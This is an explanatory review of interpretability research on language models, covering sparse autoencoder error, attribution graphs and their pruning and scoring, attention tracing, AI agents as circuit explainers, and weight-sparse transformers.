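Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error is predictable. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these, one predicting the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x and the other predicting the error's squared length, and tested both on the remaining 97,000.

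An SAE's error is always some function of the activation, but that function need not be linear, so it is informative that a linear function predicts the error. If the dictionary has no feature for some direction, the error contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can recover exactly. If the encoder instead discards any feature weaker than 1, the error is 0.9 when the feature's strength is 0.9 and zero when it is 1.1, and no linear map can reproduce that jump. Linearly predictable error is therefore what we would expect from directions the dictionary has failed to learn.

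According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm are linearly predictable, but the detailed results vary by dictionary. The regression accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The error vector was less predictable for dictionaries that were wider or had more active features. Shi, Li and colleagues add that the 15% to 72% range averages over the vector's coordinates without weighting them by variance, so "half of the error vector" need not mean half of the missing variance.

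Engels and colleagues found that the regression did more than correct for shrinkage in the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10% too short. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, whereas correcting for shrinkage alone would give a similarity near 1. Except in the first few layers, the full activation also predicted the error's size much better than simple factors did, such as which token was present or how many features were active.

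### Tokens that stay hard, and the nonlinear remainder

Larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict each token's error under a large dictionary well by multiplying its error under a smaller one by a single constant, though the predictions weakened as the difference in size grew. A larger dictionary therefore lowers the average error but does little for the contexts that a smaller one reconstructs worst.

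The average improves slowly as well. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, the researchers fitted the unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708 · (number of features)^−0.317

This gives about 31% for 16,000 features, 25% for 131,000 and 22% for a million. The fitted curve levels off at 18.6%.

Subtracting the linear prediction from the error leaves a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, this remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, and only the linear part shrank. At some other layers the remainder also fell a little. The fitted floor lies above the remainder, so if both trends continue, some linearly predictable error would remain however large the dictionary became.

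Several tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. One test measures how well a linear probe can predict a vector's squared length. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features, each either off or on, with strengths 2 and 3. Its squared length is 4 or 9 with one feature on and 13 with both. Adding twice the first coordinate to three times the second gives the same numbers, so a linear probe predicts the squared length exactly. The prediction remains good for many features if they are nearly perpendicular and seldom active together. Probes predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, and they did better on the linear part of the error than on the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer ordinary features that the dictionary has yet to learn.

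Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. A language model that read descriptions of the resulting features was about 5 percentage points worse at predicting when the nonlinear features would be active than when the linear ones would. These differences are modest, and the nonlinear part contains some structure that an SAE can learn. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the original model's extra loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

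The researchers tried to shrink the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance in two ways. The first kept the dictionary and the number of active features unchanged but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that selects features for each activation one at a time. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly affected the nonlinear part. Poor feature selection by the encoder therefore seems to explain little of the remainder.

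A second method used SAEs from neighbouring parts of the model. Since the residual stream is a running sum, features found in the stream at layer 19, and in the attention and MLP outputs added to it, might account for what the layer 20 dictionary misses. These features predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because that error is partly calculated from the reconstruction. The neighbouring features may help circuit diagrams, which usually represent this error as separate error nodes, but they leave most of it unexplained.

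### Missing features, dense structure or faulty dictionaries

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + mistakes introduced by the SAE

Dense structure is anything in the activation that a few directions can't express. The researchers suggest that the linear part of the error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because reconstructions are sums of known features. They removed features from the dictionary and added noise to the artificial activations to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the two sources closely followed the corresponding noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they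 built the artificial activations from random directions instead, so it depends on the real features resembling those that SAEs already find.

Unlearned features most plausibly explain the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose dictionaries. Less of that error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if learning features removes mainly the linear part. Apparently a general dictionary lacks room for many features that matter in a specialised field, and a narrower one can learn them. Training on a narrower range of text can therefore improve fidelity without a longer description of each token, but the dictionary then covers fewer kinds of text.

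A simulation by Korznikov and others (2026), which Shi, Li and colleagues review, also suggests that dictionaries miss rare features. Korznikov and others generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained dictionaries of the same size on them. Two common types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active.

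Dense structure could explain why the error seems to have a floor. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, and trained SAEs on random data for comparison. According to the fitted exponents, doubling the dictionary's size reduced the error by about 3% on random data and 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. A noisy component would keep the total error from falling much further. This shows that noise could produce a floor, but not that the model's activations contain noise. Shi, Li and colleagues also caution that a floor extrapolated beyond the measured sizes is not a proven limit on other methods.

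*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and argues that they are real features of the model. If so, a method that allows only a few features per token partly conflicts with how the model works. This is only indirect evidence about dark matter, because the SAEs did learn these dense features.

Some structure may be curved instead of dense. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a counting task in which a model represented the number of characters as a position along a curve in its activations. An SAE has only straight directions, so it needs many features to cover such a curve, each for a short stretch. They point out that curvature alone doesn't set a minimum error, since more features can follow the curve more closely. But it lengthens the explanation, because a reader gets a list of separate features instead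 of one quantity that varies smoothly.

Other errors come from the dictionaries themselves, including shrinkage and features that never become active. Barez and colleagues report that inactive features can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. They also describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for words starting with "s" may stay off for "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. A description of the general feature would then be wrong because of the dictionary rather than the model. They add that two dictionaries trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

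The training loss can even favour the wrong number of features. Shi, Li and colleagues cite an example by Makelov and others in which two features generated all the data. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary.

Korznikov and others also ran their simulation with all 3,200 directions equally common. The same two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Recovering them was possible, since an SAE that kept a fixed number of features active on each input recovered 99.9% in the constant-frequency tests in the paper's appendix. An SAE can reproduce most of an activation even when nearly all of its features are wrong, and this can't be detected from the unexplained variance alone.

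## From a full attribution graph to a readable story

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how its features arise from earlier ones or what they cause later. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that connects features across the whole model. In several stages, it turns a transformer's computation on one prompt into a diagram of a few labelled boxes. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model that the company has since replaced. Every stage makes the account easier to read, but most also make it less faithful to the model, by an amount that has been measured.

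### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

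Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and W_{1→ℓ} contains the directions those features write at layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training balances the squared error against a penalty for active features.

This design shortens explanations because models often repeat a step over several layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT needed only features from the first layer. But the shorter explanation may be less faithful to the model. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other, which the CLT's graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the CLT reaches the same result by a different mechanism.

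The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, and an error of 21.7%. The description of the larger model was therefore nearly three times as long per token and still had almost twice the error.

Substituting the CLT for every MLP layer at once gives a replacement model. Errors accumulate in it because each layer works on inputs that earlier approximations have distorted. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens that are too easy to predict. The figure therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary text.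 It also reflects only the error from replacing MLP layers, since the attention heads kept running normally.

### An exact match on one prompt

To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They calculate the CLT's error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. The local replacement model's activations and output then match the original's exactly.

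The match holds only on the prompt for which the error terms were computed. If an MLP layer outputs 10 and the CLT predicts 7, the error term is 3 and the total is correct. If a small change to the prompt raises the layer's output to 12 but the CLT's prediction only to 8, the old error term brings the total to 11 instead of 12. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. An exact match therefore gives no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The researchers call working in the same way mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects.

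The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. Each edge has the value

source feature's strength × weight from source to target

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, these values add up to the target's total input. Error nodes represent the part of each layer's output that the features don't explain. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing the computation back from the answer has to stop on reaching one.

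### Two scores for the graph

To measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Each edge is then a share of its target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up all the paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. Two scores follow from this:

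- The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features, without meeting an error node.

Suppose a graph's output gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its input from a token, and error nodes supply the other 20% in each case. The graph completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the chain has three features instead of one, completeness is still 0.8, while the replacement score drops to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

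The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. On a prompt with an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

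Neither score measures the percentage of the model's behaviour that the graph explains. The calculation uses absolute values, so two large contributions that cancel each other still count as a lot of influence. A feature also counts as explained even if nobody can work out what it responds to.

Other groups have since built similar graphs for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, found that CLTs generally beat separate transcoders in GPT-2 and a small Llama model, though not dramatically. They also trained one set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation is traceable, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

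*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its CLTs explained only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a graph can score well even when the CLT behind it leaves a fifth or more of that variance unexplained. The scores are higher than those for Anthropic's telephone example, but the models and prompts differ, so it is hard to say whether the newer dictionaries are better.

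### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked until their combined share of the influence reaches a threshold, then prune the edges in a similar way. When they score the smaller graph, they count the discarded nodes as errors. The table shows the results for one prompt about an acronym, including the loss in score from each reduction, calculated from the published scores.

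| Threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

The first reduction removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by only 0.04. The last removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The loss per node rises at every step, and no row stands out as the natural place to stop. The researchers describe their default thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable. For this prompt, the default graph still has 55 nodes and leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained. Other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

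One can get a small graph by training a dictionary that activates few features on any text, or by training one that activates more and pruning harder on each prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of these methods in GPT-2. For a given final graph size, the best replacement scores came from dictionaries with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph would keep. A short explanation of one prompt therefore seems to lose less when the dictionary activates more features, presumably because pruning can take account of what matters on that prompt.

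### Drawing the boxes

The researchers simplify the pruned graph further by hand, grouping features that play the same role. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters here, so the researchers group them in one box. In the finished diagram, boxes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to boxes that promote the right letter in the right position, and those lead to a box that promotes "DAG".

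Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour such a diagram accounts for. Their diagrams deliberately omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to highlight what is distinctive about a computation, but the version most readers will see is the one whose coverage of the behaviour was not measured.

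*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives figures for one such diagram, which shows how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The full graph had 1,182 features at the paper's threshold. A person had grouped 21 of them into five boxes, while the new automatic method grouped 458 features into eight.

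| Diagram | Features | Boxes | Graph completeness | Replacement score | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |

In the hand-made diagram, only 30% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt through the chosen features. The diagram shows the model getting from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both steps in the same model on a similar prompt, but they also found direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The two-step story accurately describes part of the computation but omits the shortcuts, which give the same answer.

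The automatic diagram scores better than the hand-made one and is hardly longer to read. But its boxes represent an average of 57 features each, compared with about four in the hand-made diagram, so much of its extra length is hidden inside them.

For the swap test, Birardi and Paulo gave the model the same question about a city in another state. They suppressed the features for that state's box labels, amplified the Dallas features, and checked whether the answer changed to Austin. Swapping random features never worked, and swapping the most influential features regardless of label worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, so the labels do contain information about what the features do. But the 21 features did almost as well as the 458, which suggests that the test measures whether the boxes can control the answer but doesn't detect how much they leave out. The test is also lenient, because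 a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of boxes worked, and the researchers adjusted the amplification strength when the first attempt failed.

### Do interventions confirm the graph?

An attribution graph implies what would happen if a feature were stronger or weaker, and researchers can test this by making the change in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, which disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, with the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, so the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact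 digits.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph and recorded how later features responded. The size of the response had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to the pair, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the graph usually identifies the connections that matter. However, the test kept attention patterns fixed, and under that condition a feature's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to agree with the graph. Only the indirect effects, which pass through other features, are a real test of the graph.

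Indirect effects are also where the method does worst. The researchers made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries match the original's next token more often, but they were no better at reproducing its response to these changes, and in some respects were worse.

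The tests of individual diagrams are coarser. The researchers usually changed all the features in a box at once, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their normal strength. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, even when the diagram describes their role correctly.

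### Missing causes

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Refusal-related features were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. The CLT had probably learned little from text like this. Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes blocked the important paths in many of their graphs for open models.

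The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity causes the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, we need to know why the features that promote declining were off. A single graph wouldn't have revealed this mechanism. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which activated different features.

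A more general gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. The graph then describes what information each head moves, but not why the head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows only that the model produces "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why it chose that word over all the others. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without explaining why the model chose it. The researchers consider their graphs essentially useless in cases like these.

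Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method four months later to fill this gap. A head's attention score is a query multiplied by a key, so if both come from sums of features, it expands into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × how well the head matches the two) + bias and error terms

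The researchers list the largest terms and calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys of a small group of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead suggested other typical aunts' names.

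Another example shows how a graph without attention can mislead. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and if the question says red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The features on "banana" differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

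This extra fidelity makes the explanation longer. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, a single attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their description of even the simple name examples is a dramatic oversimplification, because many other pairs contribute. They also had to give up transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Instead, they used SAEs at every layer to break the routes into single steps. The steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an edge may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

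Even so, the explanation is incomplete. For the multiple-choice question, the new method showed that the relevant heads attend to features that mark an option as correct, and adding those features to a wrong option changed the model's choice. How the model determines which option is correct remains unclear because error nodes hide the relevant inputs. The method also explains each attention score separately, but a head's attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare. The extension has been slow to spread, and CLT-Forge still fixed the attention patterns in 2026.

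### Putting features into words

Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. Addition makes these labels unusually easy to check, because one can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature responds. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many labeling mistakes this way. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The texts they had read fit both labels, because a number ending in 5 tends to follow in either case. The labels differ on sums such as 7 + 8, which ends in 5 but should activate the feature only if the first label is right.

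The label was also wrong about the algorithm. A CLT feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active for at least one of those, although neither sum is 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. An intermediate step has to detect particular combinations first, and the mislabelled feature was part of that step. The researchers expect labels to be even less accurate for subjects such as refusal, where there is no complete list of cases to check them against.

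A label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features in larger dictionaries tended to be even more specific. A box labelled "say 'during'" is a convenient summary, but it would contain different features on different prompts. A smaller dictionary with broader features would capture less of the model.

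In other cases the dictionary may lack the right unit for a short description. Lindsey and colleagues cite another study's evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain many features for particular digit combinations but no helix. The dictionary may have split the helix into many separate features, as SAEs do with the curve for counting characters. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph that explains how the model adds 57 and 39 does not directly explain how it adds numbers in general.

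Testing each feature on more than the original prompt can give better labels. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret a single graph by hand, but Birardi and Paulo's method is automatic. It has a language model write a few related prompts, then sorts features into groups by fixed rules, according to which words they respond to in each prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it responded to whatever word came just before "capital", so the method labelled it as promoting "capital". Swaps based on these labels worked for 73% of pairs of US states and 78% of pairs of book characters, but for only 42% of pairs of products and 19% of pairs of paintings.

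### AI agents as circuit explainers

Some researchers have tried using AI agents to interpret each component by forming hypotheses and running experiments to test them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one such agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six circuits that people had already explained, including the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and used GPT-5 to compare its descriptions with the published ones. The agent's explanations were broadly competitive, but so were those from a single request that included a fixed set of experimental results.

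The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit without running any experiments, and it listed specific heads and their published roles from memory. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task while working on it, and it usually avoided the original terminology, so this prior knowledge would have been easy to miss. For at least one other circuit, it could guess an explanation close to the published one without experiments.

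To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the name circuit hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, and then it dropped sharply. The drop means that memory alone can't explain the agent's answers. Accuracy may have held steady before that because the agent was partly relying on memory, or because it could still find the pattern despite the noise.

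The published explanations are not a perfect standard either. One head in the model Pythia-160M was labeled "previous token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For the name circuit, they scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. The agent's groups scored 0.03 on average, better than random groups (−0.28) but worse than the groups people had published (0.21). The test doesn't check the descriptions of the groups, which could be wrong even if the grouping is right.

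In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of recall by using 84 small transformers with known algorithms and leaving out the name task. The agent had to assign each of the 163 components one of five roles, describe what each component does, and work out the overall task. The best scores from four language models were 79% for roles, 83% for tasks and 0.59 out of 1 for descriptions. Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. The agents were considerably better at identifying the task than at explaining how each component contributes to it.

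Naming the task doesn't require much knowledge of the mechanism. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on 31 of the circuits without their prescribed sequence of observation, hypothesis and test. It identified the tasks equally often but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

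Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully in 93% of its attempts but often tested only part of its hypothesis.

The researchers also had three of the models describe a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small transformers. Gemini's main mistake was treating components whose activity only correlated with the answer as causes of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the result shows that a model can score well on small,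 tidy circuits and still explain another circuit incorrectly.

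## Building models and parts for short circuits

Most of the circuits and diagrams described so far come from models trained in the ordinary way, and a short account of such a model leaves a lot out. Researchers have tried to make short accounts more complete by training models whose computations are compact from the start and by dividing ordinary models into parts other than heads, neurons or dictionary features.

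### Training a model with most of its weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero. A neuron with few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started from a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

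The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel counts as three nodes and two edges. But an edge between two attention heads in GPT-2 small involves tens of thousands of weights, so edge counts for the two kinds of circuits aren't comparable.

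The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch and trained all the switches together to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. An on/off switch provides no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Nodes that are off take their average value over the training data. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion.

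The researchers compared a sparse model and a dense one that predict Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuit's nodes, with the rest of the network intact, severely damaged performance, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs for these tasks and can't easily replace.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

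The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and promotes the matching closing mark.

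This is close to a complete account of the task in a few sentences. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so even the unused edges are few enough to inspect. However, the researchers chose to interpret these three circuits because they seemed simple, and they spent about a day on each, partly to remove unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left in.

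Another of the three circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A channel in an attention head detects opening brackets, and the head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. A later head promotes a double bracket if the average exceeds a threshold.

This explanation predicts specific mistakes. Suppose the detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a nested list with two opening brackets, its average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, the same as in a flat list with one opening bracket after 20. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full, unpruned model does. The researchers also got it to close a flat list with two brackets instead of one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Even dense models of similar ability made mistakes on the long lists. These successful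 predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss.

The explanation of the bracket circuit is still a simplification. The six channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and it omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more. The researchers also merged some apparently redundant nodes by hand. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task, but they are optimistic that the quotation-mark circuit could be traced that way. Even when nearly all of a model's weights are zero, turning a list of parts into a readable explanation loses detail on a task only slightly harder than matching quotation marks.

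### What sparsity costs and what width adds

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. The researchers compared models of several widths and found that widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

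Width therefore changes the trade-off, at least between capability and circuit size in small models. The researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Current hardware processes scattered nonzero weights much less efficiently than full matrices. The researchers accept that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

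Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models' representations correspond in a few places, but not that the dense model follows the sparse model's nine-edge procedure.

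The method may also stop producing short explanations on harder tasks. The researchers expect very large circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models, even on optimistic assumptions, because each node is so small. They also say capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, sparse training couldn't make the explanation short without changing what the model can do.

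### The same pruning on a nonsense task

A researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiments on short English stories. One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Mia ran home," with "he" or "she", and another was a simplified version of the name task. On both, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

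The researcher then replaced the right answers to the pronoun task with nonsense: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There is no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05, which means a typical probability above 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still a small number. Similarly, earlier researchers had found that choosing which weights to keep in a vision model can produce good performance even if all the weights are random.

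The circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the end of the pronoun prompt to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends to every token equally. The circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining value nodes are strongly active only on names. Anyone who interpreted this circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

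Individual nodes also changed roles. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. A researcher who labels nodes by their behaviour in the pruned circuit can therefore describe that circuit accurately but be wrong about the full model.

A further test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right next word is "him", meaning Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit can get them right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed pairs and 0.81 on same-gender pairs, so it can't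 have relied on the second rule.

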